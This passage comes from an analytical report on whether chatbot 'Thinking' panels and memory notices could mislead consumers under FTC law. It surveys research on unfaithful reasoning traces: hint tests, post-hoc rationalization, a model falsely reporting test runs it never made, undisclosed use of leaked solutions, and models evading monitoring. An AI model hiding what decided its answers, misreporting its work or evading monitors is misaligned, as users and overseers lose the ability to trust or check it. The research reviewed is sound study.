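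On many questions, these readers formed the same idea of what the model was doing, and that idea was usually wrong. Their agreement helps the FTC answer a company that might argue a reasoning trace is too vague to convey any particular message. The result also suggests that publishing the raw trace would not be enough for users to understand how the model used it.

The study falls well short of proving an implied claim, though, because the researchers told participants that exactly one of the four sentences was crucial. Even someone who regarded the whole trace as filler had to pick one. Researchers running a copy test would first ask participants what the text conveyed, if anything, about how the model reached its answer.

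The experiment also measured something narrower than the strong reading. A sentence can change how the model words its next step without affecting its answer. Someone who picked the restatement in the sprint problem got the question wrong, but she was right that the 60 meters mattered to the total of 540. She might have failed the test even though she understood which considerations decided the answer. The study also didn't include anything like the brother's remark, which influences the answer but never appears in the trace. Participants read raw traces about arithmetic, whereas the mattress buyer may have seen a short summary of reasoning about a purchase.

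### What people believe about memory and deletion

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organization, catalogues 37 manipulative or deceptive design patterns that could occur in chatbots. They include false assurances of privacy and obstacles to deleting an account. The catalogue is compiled from earlier design research and describes how each pattern might affect users. It helps identify which displays to test, but it doesn't measure what users believe about them.

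Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024) and found that users' mistaken ideas about how the systems worked limited their awareness of privacy risks. The interviews revealed confusion about what happens to a conversation, but they took place before ChatGPT had saved memories and so didn't cover what people understand by a notice that reads "Memory deleted".

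Research on older products is more specific about deletion. For *"If I press delete, it's gone"* (2018), Murillo and colleagues interviewed 22 people about deleting data online and found two broad views of how deletion works. Some people did not think beyond the interface, so they thought an item was gone once it disappeared from the screen. Others knew that the company had servers behind the screen, though they varied in how much detail they could give.

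Someone with the first view would probably take "Memory deleted" to mean that the chatbot no longer had the fact about her back in any form. Someone with the second might suspect that a backup still held a copy, but suspecting this is different from expecting the chatbot to keep using an old conversation. Either could be a reasonable consumer. A study of 22 people can identify these views but can't measure how common each one is, and the FTC would need at least a rough figure to show that a significant minority was misled.

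*Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), a larger study by Wu and colleagues, tested the wording of a privacy display directly. Each of 460 participants saw one of 13 explanations of private browsing: 12 from the desktop and mobile versions of six browsers, and one control. Participants then answered questions about what would happen in 20 situations. The browsers' explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions tested, including the belief that private browsing prevents websites from tracking visitors.

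This design would suit memory controls. Researchers could show people ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" option and ask whether the chatbot could still use a fact from a past chat. They could also show a conversation with no "Memory updated" line and ask whether the system had kept anything from it. The browser results give reason to expect that some people would read too much into both displays, but researchers would have to measure the percentages for chatbots separately.

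### The claim that 90% of outputs go unchecked

The FTC took the figure of over 90% for unchecked outputs in its July 2026 proposal from a Forbes column about Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026).

Anthropic studied 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Automated classifiers marked 11 kinds of behavior as present or absent in each conversation. Users visibly checked important facts and claims in 8.7% of the conversations, which is the figure Szóka and colleagues cite.

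Anthropic counted conversations, while the FTC wrote about how often consumers accept outputs. One person can have many conversations, and one conversation can contain dozens of factual claims. Anthropic would count a conversation as checked even if the user checked only one claim out of 20. The share of claims that go unchecked could therefore be even higher than the FTC's figure.

The figure may also understate checking, because Anthropic could see only what users typed in the chat. Anthropic acknowledges that users may have compared an answer with their own knowledge or tested it elsewhere. In its *How people check Claude's work*, which drew on 129 participants in its Claude Academy, checking usually meant comparing the output with something external. If the mattress buyer looked up the return policy on the shop's website, Anthropic's classifiers would not have detected this. Some conversations,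 such as those about the look of a web page, may also have contained little that needed checking.

Other measurements have produced quite different results. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations from several chatbots, and found that users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them. Its definition was broader than Anthropic's because it included asking "Are you sure?" and proposing a correction. The study also excluded answers that received no reply. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of a sample it had labeled as checks or challenges.

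In a survey reported in National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 17.4% of AI users said they always verified AI-generated information, about 12% said they rarely or never did, and the remaining 70% or so fell in between. Most respondents said they used Google to check answers, which would not show up in a chat log. People may exaggerate how careful they are, but the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that nine in ten users never check.

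The critics' main objection would still hold even if researchers could measure perfectly whether users check recommendations, because relying on a recommendation doesn't show what a user believes about how the system works. If the mattress buyer accepts the recommendation without checking it, she may think the panel listed every consideration that mattered, or she may have ignored the panel because the chatbot had given her good advice before.

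Buyers who accept the strong reading, that the panel gives the real reasons, could even check more, because those reasons give them a list of things to verify, starting with the return policies. Biswas and Lin say their categories record visible acts, not private trust, and the FTC's figure has the same limit.

### A hypothetical copy test

The FTC could get better evidence by testing the panel on users. Suppose it commissions a survey of 800 adults who use chatbots. The results in this example are invented.

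The survey firm assigns participants at random to two groups of 400. Everyone sees the same mattress conversation, including the remark about the brother, and the same recommendation. One group also sees the "Thinking" panel fill with sentences about firmness, back pain, price and returns. The control group waits just as long but sees a progress bar labelled "Preparing answer" instead.

The interviewer first asks an open question: "What, if anything, did the screen tell you about how the chatbot reached its recommendation?" Participants then choose from several statements shown in random order. One expresses the strong reading, "It showed all the important considerations that decided the recommendation." Another is that the screen showed some considerations but perhaps not all. Participants can also answer that it didn't show how the chatbot decided, or that they don't know.

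In the group that saw the trace, 184 people (46%) choose the strong reading. So do 72 people (18%) in the control group, who saw no trace. Some of them may be guessing or picking the statement that sounds most agreeable. Others may already believe that chatbots always disclose their reasons, or may have relied on the answer itself, which gives firmness and easy returns as its reasons.

These influences should be about equally common in the group that saw the trace, because the firm assigned people at random. Subtracting 18% from 46% removes them and leaves a net 28%, the survey's estimate of the share of people who took the strong reading because of the panel. The margin of error for groups of this size is about six percentage points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

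With this control, the 28% measures the effect of the whole panel, including its label. To find out whether the word "Thinking" caused this effect, the firm would have to show the control group the same sentences under a label such as "Working notes". If the result were then 44% against 46%, changing the label would do almost nothing, and the FTC would have to base its case on the sentences.

A net 28% would probably be enough for an American court to find that a significant minority received the message, if the court accepted the survey's method. In Firestone v. FTC (1973), a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. The survey would be less persuasive under the EU's test of how the average consumer typically reacts, since fewer than half of participants chose the strong reading even before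 the subtraction.

The company would first attack the method, and could argue that the statement about "all the important considerations" put an idea into participants' heads. That objection would be somewhat weaker if a quarter of the people who saw the panel had answered the open question by saying that the panel showed why the chatbot chose the second mattress. But a court might find that these answers supported only the milder message, because "it showed why" is not quite the same as "it left nothing important out".

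The company could also argue that survey participants pay closer attention than ordinary users do. If its usage records showed that only one user in ten ever opened the panel, the 28% would describe people who had read the text, not the public. The FTC could reply that the display is meant for the people who open the panel, much as it judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by its effect on doctors. That reply would be weaker if the survey had recruited chatbot users in general without asking whether they ever read such panels.

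A test of "Memory deleted" would need a different control, such as the notice "Removed from your memory list". The interviewer could ask whether the chatbot might still use the fact about the buyer's back if it also appeared in an old conversation. If many more people answered "no" after seeing "Memory deleted", the FTC would have evidence that people read the wording as promising more than the removal of one stored note. If people answered "no" equally often after either notice, they might have formed that belief using other products. The FTC could then argue that the company had left out a fact users needed, but it would have a harder time showing that the notice's wording misled them.

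## How far displayed reasoning matches what produced the answer

Even if a copy test showed that many users adopt the strong reading of the reasoning panel, the FTC would still have to show that this reading is false, either because the trace doesn't match the computation that produced the answer or because the summary doesn't match the trace. In the mattress exchange, the buyer would see the same panel if the brother's remark had changed the recommendation without appearing in the trace, or if the trace had discussed his opinion at length and the summarizer had dropped it.

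*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) attributes the gap between computation and trace to the fact that a model computes its answer from both the user's prompt and the trace. Information in the prompt can therefore reach the answer by two routes. It can pass through the trace, as when the model writes that the second mattress is firmer and then uses that sentence to recommend it. It can also go straight from the prompt to the answer, because the model can still read the remark about the brother when it writes its recommendation. On this account, a trace is faithful when the information that matters to the answer passes through it.

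Reading a reasoning trace can't reveal factors that influenced the answer but don't appear in the trace. Most researchers therefore change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the trace mentions what they changed.

### The hint test

The best-known version of this method is the hint test. Researchers ask a model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers. They then repeat the questions with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option, because the hint very probably caused those changes. They then count how many of the traces for those questions mention the hint.

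Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted option on 200 of them. If 50 of those 200 traces mention the hint, the score is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count. Models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a careful version of the test subtracts an estimate of the switches that would have happened without the hint.

Anthropic ran the test in 2025 on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as the professor's opinion or a line of fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Averaged across all types of hint, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For hints with the unauthorized-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

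The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. Claude learned to take the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios fewer than 2% of its traces mentioned the hint. Many traces argued for the wrong answer instead. Similarly, the mattress buyer would allege that the panel showed plausible reasons for a recommendation that something else had decided.

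Both models are now long out of date, and Anthropic advised caution about the results. Multiple-choice quizzes are unlike most real tasks, the hints were contrived, and the questions may have been easy enough for the models to answer without using their traces. Anthropic suggested that a harder task might make models write out more of their real reasoning, but in its own experiment, traces were less faithful on the harder questions.

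### The same models on ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful traces without planting hints. They asked 15 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar is south of the river. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the right answers are no and yes.

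Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, so the river could not be the more southerly of the two. By the same reasoning, the answer to the second question is "yes". The model instead answered "no" again, writing that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any practical sense. A user who saw either trace alone would have little reason to doubt it. Over 200 runs of each question, the model answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

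The study used 4,834 pairs of questions on subjects such as locations, film release dates and book lengths, and ran each question ten times. It had a strict rule for calling a pair unfaithful. Suppose a model is right nine times out of ten when the correct answer is "no" but only twice out of ten on the reversed question, where the correct answer is "yes", so it answers "no" 17 times out of 20. The study counted such a pair as unfaithful only if the model also leaned toward "no" across the whole group of similar questions.

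By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on about 13% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 7%, and DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned before answering, was unfaithful on 0.04%, or two of 4,834 pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, meaning that the model leans toward an answer first and then produces an argument for it. They found signs of this lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, but they concede that they haven't established the cause. Rewording a question may instead lead the model to recall different facts, which may then change the answer.

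#### Why the figures differ so much

Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the decisive hint about three times in four on Anthropic's test, but it failed only about once in 2,400 pairs on the ordinary questions. Both results can be right because the rates have different denominators. Anthropic's rate includes only answers that the hint changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair, including the great majority on which the model showed no sign of any hidden influence.

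Suppose that a stray remark changes the recommendation in 400 of 10,000 shopping conversations, and that 300 of those 400 traces omit the remark. The hint test would give a score of 25%, which critics would quote, because only 100 of the 400 traces mention the remark. The company would instead quote the share of all conversations in which the trace omits a remark that changed the recommendation, which is 3%.

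The methods also detect different failures. The paired questions reveal a hidden influence only when it makes the model contradict itself. A model that always favored well-known brands, and always gave a plausible reason, might not produce a single unfaithful pair, so the low rates are better read as a minimum.

For a consumer who asks a plain factual question, the paired questions are the better guide, and their results for reasoning models are fairly reassuring. But consumers often give something very like a hint when they mention a doctor's guess, a friend's opinion or a brand they already like. The mattress buyer did this, so the hint test is closer to her case, even though it used exam questions and odder hints. There is no known measurement of how often such remarks change a chatbot's product advice, so there is no real figure to replace the 400 in the example.

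### Models from late 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Mehta gave 11 models exam questions with embedded hints that all pointed to wrong answers (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). When the instructions asked only for step-by-step thinking, the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The 20.7% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 25% because Mehta counted every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it and answered correctly. If the model ignored a hint, a trace that doesn't mention it omits nothing that decided the answer. The 382 trials in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint are more relevant. They make up about one in ten of the main trials in which Mehta hadn't told the model to report hints. Some were probably ordinary mistakes, which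 can't be identified because Mehta didn't compare each answer with one given without the hint.

One of Mehta's hints, that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B, closely resembles the brother's remark. With this hint, models chose the suggested answer 45.5% of the time, more often than with any other kind of hint, and mentioned the hint in 43.6% of trials.

Mehta also told the models to look for hints and report them. In the main experiment, they mentioned every hint. But under the same instruction they also reported hints in 68% of questions that contained none, and in a separate comparison their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. A company apparently can't get complete traces just by asking the model for them. These figures are rough, because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "notice" and "verified", and nobody checked the results by hand.

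One model's score is a poor predictor of another's. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran the hint test on openly available reasoning models and found that the highest and lowest scores were about 50 percentage points apart.

#### What the developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, uses other measures, including a score for "unfaithful thinking". This score rates whether the thinking text would surprise someone who had seen only the output meant for the user. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on it than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Because the score compares the thinking text with the output, it would miss a consideration that appears in neither, which might be the case with the brother's remark.

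Anthropic also set coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into files the model could read. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. This figure covers only the model's final message, so its reasoning trace may still have mentioned the leak.

A third method comes closer to examining the model's computation. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes in English a model's internal activity at a given word, and had another model compare the descriptions with what Mythos 5.1 had written. In some transcripts, Mythos 5.1 left out a caveat that its internal activity apparently represented as important. In others, it weighed a harmful action at length after apparently settling on it. In one coding session, it wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second had won "decisively" in its runs,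 though it had run nothing. At those words, the tool described the model as having "never actually ran it in the session".

Most of these examples came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose the transcripts because its monitoring had flagged them. The examples show that such mismatches occur, but not how often. The English descriptions may also be wrong.

OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well someone reading the trace can detect what the model is doing, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models at keeping a forbidden word out of its thinking when told to. Anthropic treats this as weak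 evidence that the model is harder to monitor. These results have little bearing on ordinary shopping advice, because no one tells the chatbot to hide an influence such as the customer's brother. But they suggest that a company can't assume its next model will have more faithful traces than its last.

Some reports on traces are more favorable. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". But a trace can accurately predict a model's behavior and still omit one of the reasons for it.

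### Asking the chatbot why

A buyer who distrusted the panel might ask the chatbot why it chose the second mattress. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such explanations match a reason they had planted in the trace.

Researchers asked three open models for 50 different lists, including the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an expected item, such as Einstein, and these items appeared in over 99% of the lists the models originally produced. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace as if the model had written it. One such sentence said to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. When the inserted sentences were milder, the expected item appeared in 44% of DeepSeek R1's lists and in 14% or fewer of those from the two Qwen models.

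When the researchers asked why the item was missing, Qwen3-235B gave the planted reason 71% of the time, R1 35% and the smaller Qwen3-8B 14%. When the planted reason was instead hatred of humans, the figures fell to 18%, 5% and 1%. The other replies offered different explanations, such as a wish to include a variety of fields.

The experiment shows that a trace can strongly influence the answer. It also shows that a later explanation is a separate text, which may be unfaithful even when the trace is faithful. The buyer would therefore learn little from a reply that her brother's opinion had played no part. Asking a leading question may not help her either. Mehta's models almost always answered yes when asked directly whether they had noticed a hint, but Mehta cautions that the question itself may prompt that answer.

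### How much of the text does any work

The planted sentences influenced the answers because they bore directly on them. Much of what a model writes on its own may matter less. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 classify short film review excerpts from a standard dataset as positive or negative. Only about 14% of the steps it wrote were necessary to the answer. When asked to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote more steps, but the necessary share rose only to 15.4%. This task hardly requires a chain of reasoning, so the share could be much higher on a difficult problem.

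*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work by Boppana and colleagues on what they call performative reasoning, in which a model keeps generating text long after its answer is fixed. If a mattress recommendation was already fixed when the second sentence of the trace ended, the later sentences about returns and price played no part in choosing it. The buyer would still see those sentences appear one by one, as though the choice had not yet been made.

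Researchers can also test a trace by checking whether a reader can predict the answer from it. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 27B, using situations in which being honest had a downside. It cut the model's traces off just before they revealed a decision and had another model predict whether the final recommendation would be honest or deceptive. The predictions were right for about 97% of the traces that led to honest recommendations and 53% of those that led to deceptive ones.

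The traces were more informative than the paper implies by describing the 53% as no better than chance, since the guesser wrongly predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest traces. Together, the figures suggest that roughly half of the deceptive recommendations had a visible warning in the trace, and the rest followed text that looked much like honest deliberation.

### Is a trace an explanation?

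Barez, Wu and colleagues draw the most skeptical conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they argue that a trace is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They consider a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the trace discloses all the relevant causes of the answer.

One proposed test for the second condition is to replace a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. In the mattress exchange, an investigator would change "the second mattress is firmer" to "the second mattress is softer" in the trace and have the model continue from there. If it still recommended the second mattress, firmness was probably not a reason for the original recommendation.

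Mismatches between the displayed reasoning and the actual calculation are easy to spot in arithmetic. In one example, a trace gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, but a later step uses the correct figure, 13, without acknowledging the correction. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have reached the right one some other way. In another example, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with other addition features. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method of carrying digits taught in school.

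Barez and colleagues also looked at 1,000 recent research papers that used chain of thought and estimated that about a quarter treated it as a way of interpreting the model. They offer this as a criticism of their field, but it would also help the FTC answer the comparison with people who believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, because it is hardly foolish for a consumer to assume what many published researchers assume.

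The usual reply is that a trace can be informative without being complete. Barez and colleagues partly agree. They don't require a trace to match the internal computation step for step, and they allow that an incomplete one can give enough insight for a particular task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A model that can't solve a problem without writing out the intermediate steps has to put them in the trace, where a reader can find them.

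Much of the disagreement is about what the trace is for. A safety team watching for a model that plans sabotage can tolerate many omissions, because a complicated plan probably has to appear in the text at some point. That argument is much weaker for the mattress panel. The remark "my brother swears by it" can sway a model without any step-by-step reasoning, so it can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. Evidence that traces help catch complicated misconduct is therefore weak evidence that they reveal simple nudges, which are probably much more common in consumer advice.

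### Summaries compared with traces

Almost all of these experiments used raw traces or step-by-step text that the model wrote in its reply. Users of the large American chatbots instead see a summary written by another model, and very little public evidence shows how well that summary matches the trace. The companies hold both texts but are not known to have published a comparison.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) contains the only direct comparison found between hidden reasoning and its displayed summary. For Claude models solving programming problems, the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. In a smaller comparison on 18 mathematics competition problems, the answer appeared in Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning before the model had derived it in nine cases, and the summary showed the same order in eight of those nine.

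In eight of the nine cases, the summarizer did not make the reasoning look more orderly than it was by putting the derivation first, which modestly supports Anthropic's statement that summaries preserve the key ideas. But nine cases are far too few to estimate how often summaries mislead, and the order of steps in a mathematics problem is easy to preserve. The comparison doesn't show whether a summarizer that cuts four-fifths of the text would keep a passing reference to someone's brother.

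A company could find out by extending the hint test to the summaries. In the earlier example, 50 of 200 traces (25%) mentioned the hint. If the summaries kept 40 of those mentions, the display would score 20%, and most of the omissions would originate with the model that did the reasoning. If the summaries kept only ten, the display would score 5%, and the summarizer would have removed most of the mentions.

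Outsiders who run the hint test on a closed model can score only the displayed reasoning, so they can't tell whether the reasoning model or the summarizing model left the hint out. This hardly affects whether the panel misleads users, who see only the display. It matters much more when a company argues that omissions are a technical limit, because the company can check a summary against the original trace.

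### Which findings contradict which reading

None of the experiments on raw traces contradicts the weak reading, because in all of them the model generated the text before its answer. When the product displays a summary, the weak reading can hold only in its charitable version, that the summary fairly condenses the model's own text. The small comparison of Claude summaries supports that version, and no known result contradicts it.

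The findings on unnecessary steps and performative reasoning contradict a slightly stronger claim that users might easily assume, that the displayed steps helped produce the answer. The planted sentences show that text in a trace can help produce an answer, but whether a given sentence did so depends on the task and the model.

The hint tests and the paired questions contradict only the strong reading. In each case the trace may describe real steps, but it leaves out something that apparently decided the answer. One such omission makes the strong reading false for that answer, but the rates vary too much between models and tasks to show how often it is false in a particular product. Two of the most striking figures are not evidence for or against either reading, because Anthropic's 70.1% for leaked solutions concerns the final message and the low disclosure rates in Hao and colleagues' study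 concern explanations written afterwards. They would be better evidence in a case about the reasons a chatbot gives in its answer, such as "I recommend the second mattress because it is firmer."

To prove the strong reading false for the mattress panel, the FTC would need to run a hint test on the model the company used at the time, with shopping questions and remarks from friends and relatives. It would also need to score the summaries that users saw. No published study has done this.

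## How far memory displays match what is stored and used

Memory displays should be easier to check than reasoning traces, because the company can look up whether a stored note exists. Outsiders have to infer what the system holds from data exports and the chatbot's answers. A display can indicate that the system saved something, that a list shows everything the system remembers, that a particular memory shaped an answer, or that the system has deleted something. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

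### "This was saved"

OpenAI built ChatGPT's saved memories on a tool called "bio". In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) published OpenAI's instruction to the model about this tool. To save something, the model sends a message to the tool, and the text of that message appears in the model's context in later conversations. If the model writes "I'll remember that" without sending the message, it has not saved a memory.

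The company's interface produces notices such as "Memory updated", and the company can program them to appear only after a save has succeeded. A false notice is therefore a false statement by the company, which it could catch by comparing notices with the tool's records. The model generates sentences such as "I'll remember that", and if nothing was saved, the company would probably defend the sentence as a hallucination. That defense is weaker than it would be for a wrong answer to a history question, because ordinary software could detect that no save followed. The sentence may still come true if chat history reference is on, because the system can later draw on the conversation without a saved note.

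ChatGPT saves most memories without a request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the memories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained copies of their data under European data protection law and donated them. The files contained 2,050 entries recording a memory change by the bio tool, from 65 of the 80 users. The researchers searched the user message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries (4%) followed such a request, so ChatGPT had apparently created the other 96% without being asked.

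The paper may have missed some requests because the search words it lists are all English, and 48 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But a larger sample supports the same conclusion. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in 0.6% of the memories. GPT-5 labelled the entries in a quick first pass, and Garimella warns that the results may contain errors.

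Both studies found sensitive material. In Dash and colleagues' sample, 28% of entries contained personal data, a broad legal category that includes a person's name. Only 7% of entries fell into the specially protected categories, such as health and religion, though an article on the journalism site CJR, *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), calls the full 28% sensitive data. Health was the most common protected category, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the labels, which matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

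At the time of that study, OpenAI said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. It now warns in a help article that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Garimella looked for a narrower category, highly sensitive content, and found it in 84 memories, or 0.7%. These included 23 medical records, some listing drugs and doses, and two entries that reproduced a password or an access token in full. Another 703 memories identified people other than the user, so ChatGPT could store a memory about the mattress buyer's brother without his knowledge.

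The notes were mostly accurate. A model compared them with users' full histories and rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

CJR counted the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's memory documentation. The 96% figure seems to contradict that phrase, but OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. If "control" means that users can inspect and delete the notes afterwards, the phrase could still be true, provided the list is complete and the delete button works.

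### "This list is everything"

When ChatGPT's memory consisted only of saved notes, a user could read the whole list and delete any item. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process called dreaming in April 2025, which builds memories from past chats, and in June 2026 began moving users to a stronger version, along with the memory summary. Willison complained that the 2025 change "removes that control completely".

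According to OpenAI's help article, the summary may leave out minor details, details "unsuitable for the summary", and details whose source ChatGPT doesn't show separately. The article doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive details are sometimes considered unsuitable, the summary may leave out the facts a user would most want to delete. The background process also makes the "Memory updated" line less informative, since a line shown during a conversation can't show what the system stores afterward.

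Companies may have ordinary commercial reasons for showing users less than they store. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the early design of memory for Microsoft's Bing. The team's first idea was to let users see and edit their profiles, but people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team "had to hide it". If a chatbot company had a similar history, the FTC could use it to show that gaps in its displayed memories came from a design choice rather than a technical limit.

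In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured the gaps in five chatbots in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, from blood type to family estrangement, and chose values that a model was unlikely to guess. An automated browser held ordinary conversations on free accounts, mentioning these facts without asking the chatbot to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. They looked at the visible memory list, asked the chatbot what it remembered about the user, and then asked about each attribute by name.

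ChatGPT's list showed 33 of the 83 attributes. Asking it generally what it remembers, which OpenAI suggests, produced only 26. The researchers recovered 67 using all methods combined, about twice as many as the list showed. Across the five chatbots, questions about named attributes recovered an average of 21 percentage points more than the lists did.

The first two columns of figures below count attributes out of 83, after Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. The last column gives the share of direct questions that the chatbot answered with the correct fact after they deleted the saved memories too.

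| Chatbot | Shown in the memory list | Recovered by any method | Correct answers after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 67 | 26.7% |
| Replika | 32 | 49 | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 0 | 33 | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0 | 28 | 0.0% |
| Claude | 21 | 26 | 0.6% |

ChatGPT may have taken some of the missing facts from deleted chats that were still awaiting erasure, since OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to erase them. These results therefore don't necessarily show that ChatGPT has a hidden store of memories. Either way, a user reading the list wouldn't see all the facts ChatGPT used.

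OpenAI warns that its summary is incomplete, so the gap doesn't show that it made a false statement either. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* is much more definite: "You can see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic". Claude's list was the most complete in the audit, but it still lacked five of the 26 attributes the researchers recovered. Anthropic has since moved users to a new memory system, so the audit may not describe the current one. If the gap persisted, though, Anthropic would be more exposed than OpenAI, even with a more complete list, because it expressly claimed that users can see everything.

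Asking the chatbot what it has stored does not replace a complete list. In one of the audit's examples, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when the researchers asked for it directly, then disclosed it when they worded the prompt differently.

### "This memory shaped the answer"

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's Sources list in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported at the time that the list shows "some of the context" ChatGPT used. Such a list can omit a memory that changed the answer or include one that the model received but that did not affect the answer.

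Willison encountered an unlisted influence in 2025, before the list existed. After asking an OpenAI model to guess where a photograph was taken, Willison realized that the model had access to earlier chats showing that its user was in Half Moon Bay. The guess therefore didn't show that the model could locate the photograph through image analysis, and Willison repeated the experiment from scratch.

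Memory can also affect an answer indirectly. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a dietary preference, when it writes a web search query. Suppose a user with a bowel disease asks for restaurants and ChatGPT adds her diet to the search. The answer would cite real web pages, but those citations wouldn't show why the search found those restaurants.

Researchers could test a Sources list much as they test reasoning traces. Garimella suggests part of the method, which is to build accounts with different memories, ask them the same questions and compare the answers. Researchers would then need to check the list against the results. Suppose ChatGPT recommends gentle exercise in 90 of 100 runs when an illness is in memory and in 40 of 100 when it isn't. The memory then accounts for about 50 of the 90 recommendations. If the illness appears in the Sources list in only 30 runs,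 the list omits it from at least about 20 of the answers that the memory changed. No published test of this kind is known, so the claim that a listed memory shaped an answer remains the least examined of the four.

### "This has been deleted"

OpenAI's documentation shows that deleting one chat may remove little of the information ChatGPT holds about a user. Suppose the mattress buyer tells ChatGPT on June 1 that she has Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel condition, uploads a letter from her hospital and asks what she can eat. A few days later, she mentions the disease again in a second chat while asking for help planning a trip. She has also connected her Gmail account. On June 10 she deletes the first chat.

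The chat disappears from her screen immediately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, or by July 10. It makes exceptions for security, legal obligations, and chats it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account.

The fact about her illness may remain in at least five other places. If ChatGPT saved it as a memory, that memory remains. The memory summary may still mention it. ChatGPT can still draw on the second chat when it references chat history. The hospital letter may be in her Library, because deleting a chat doesn't delete a file that ChatGPT saved separately. Her hospital's emails are still in Gmail, and ChatGPT may use them while the account is connected. If she disconnects it, OpenAI stops future access but keeps any conversation that has already used the emails.

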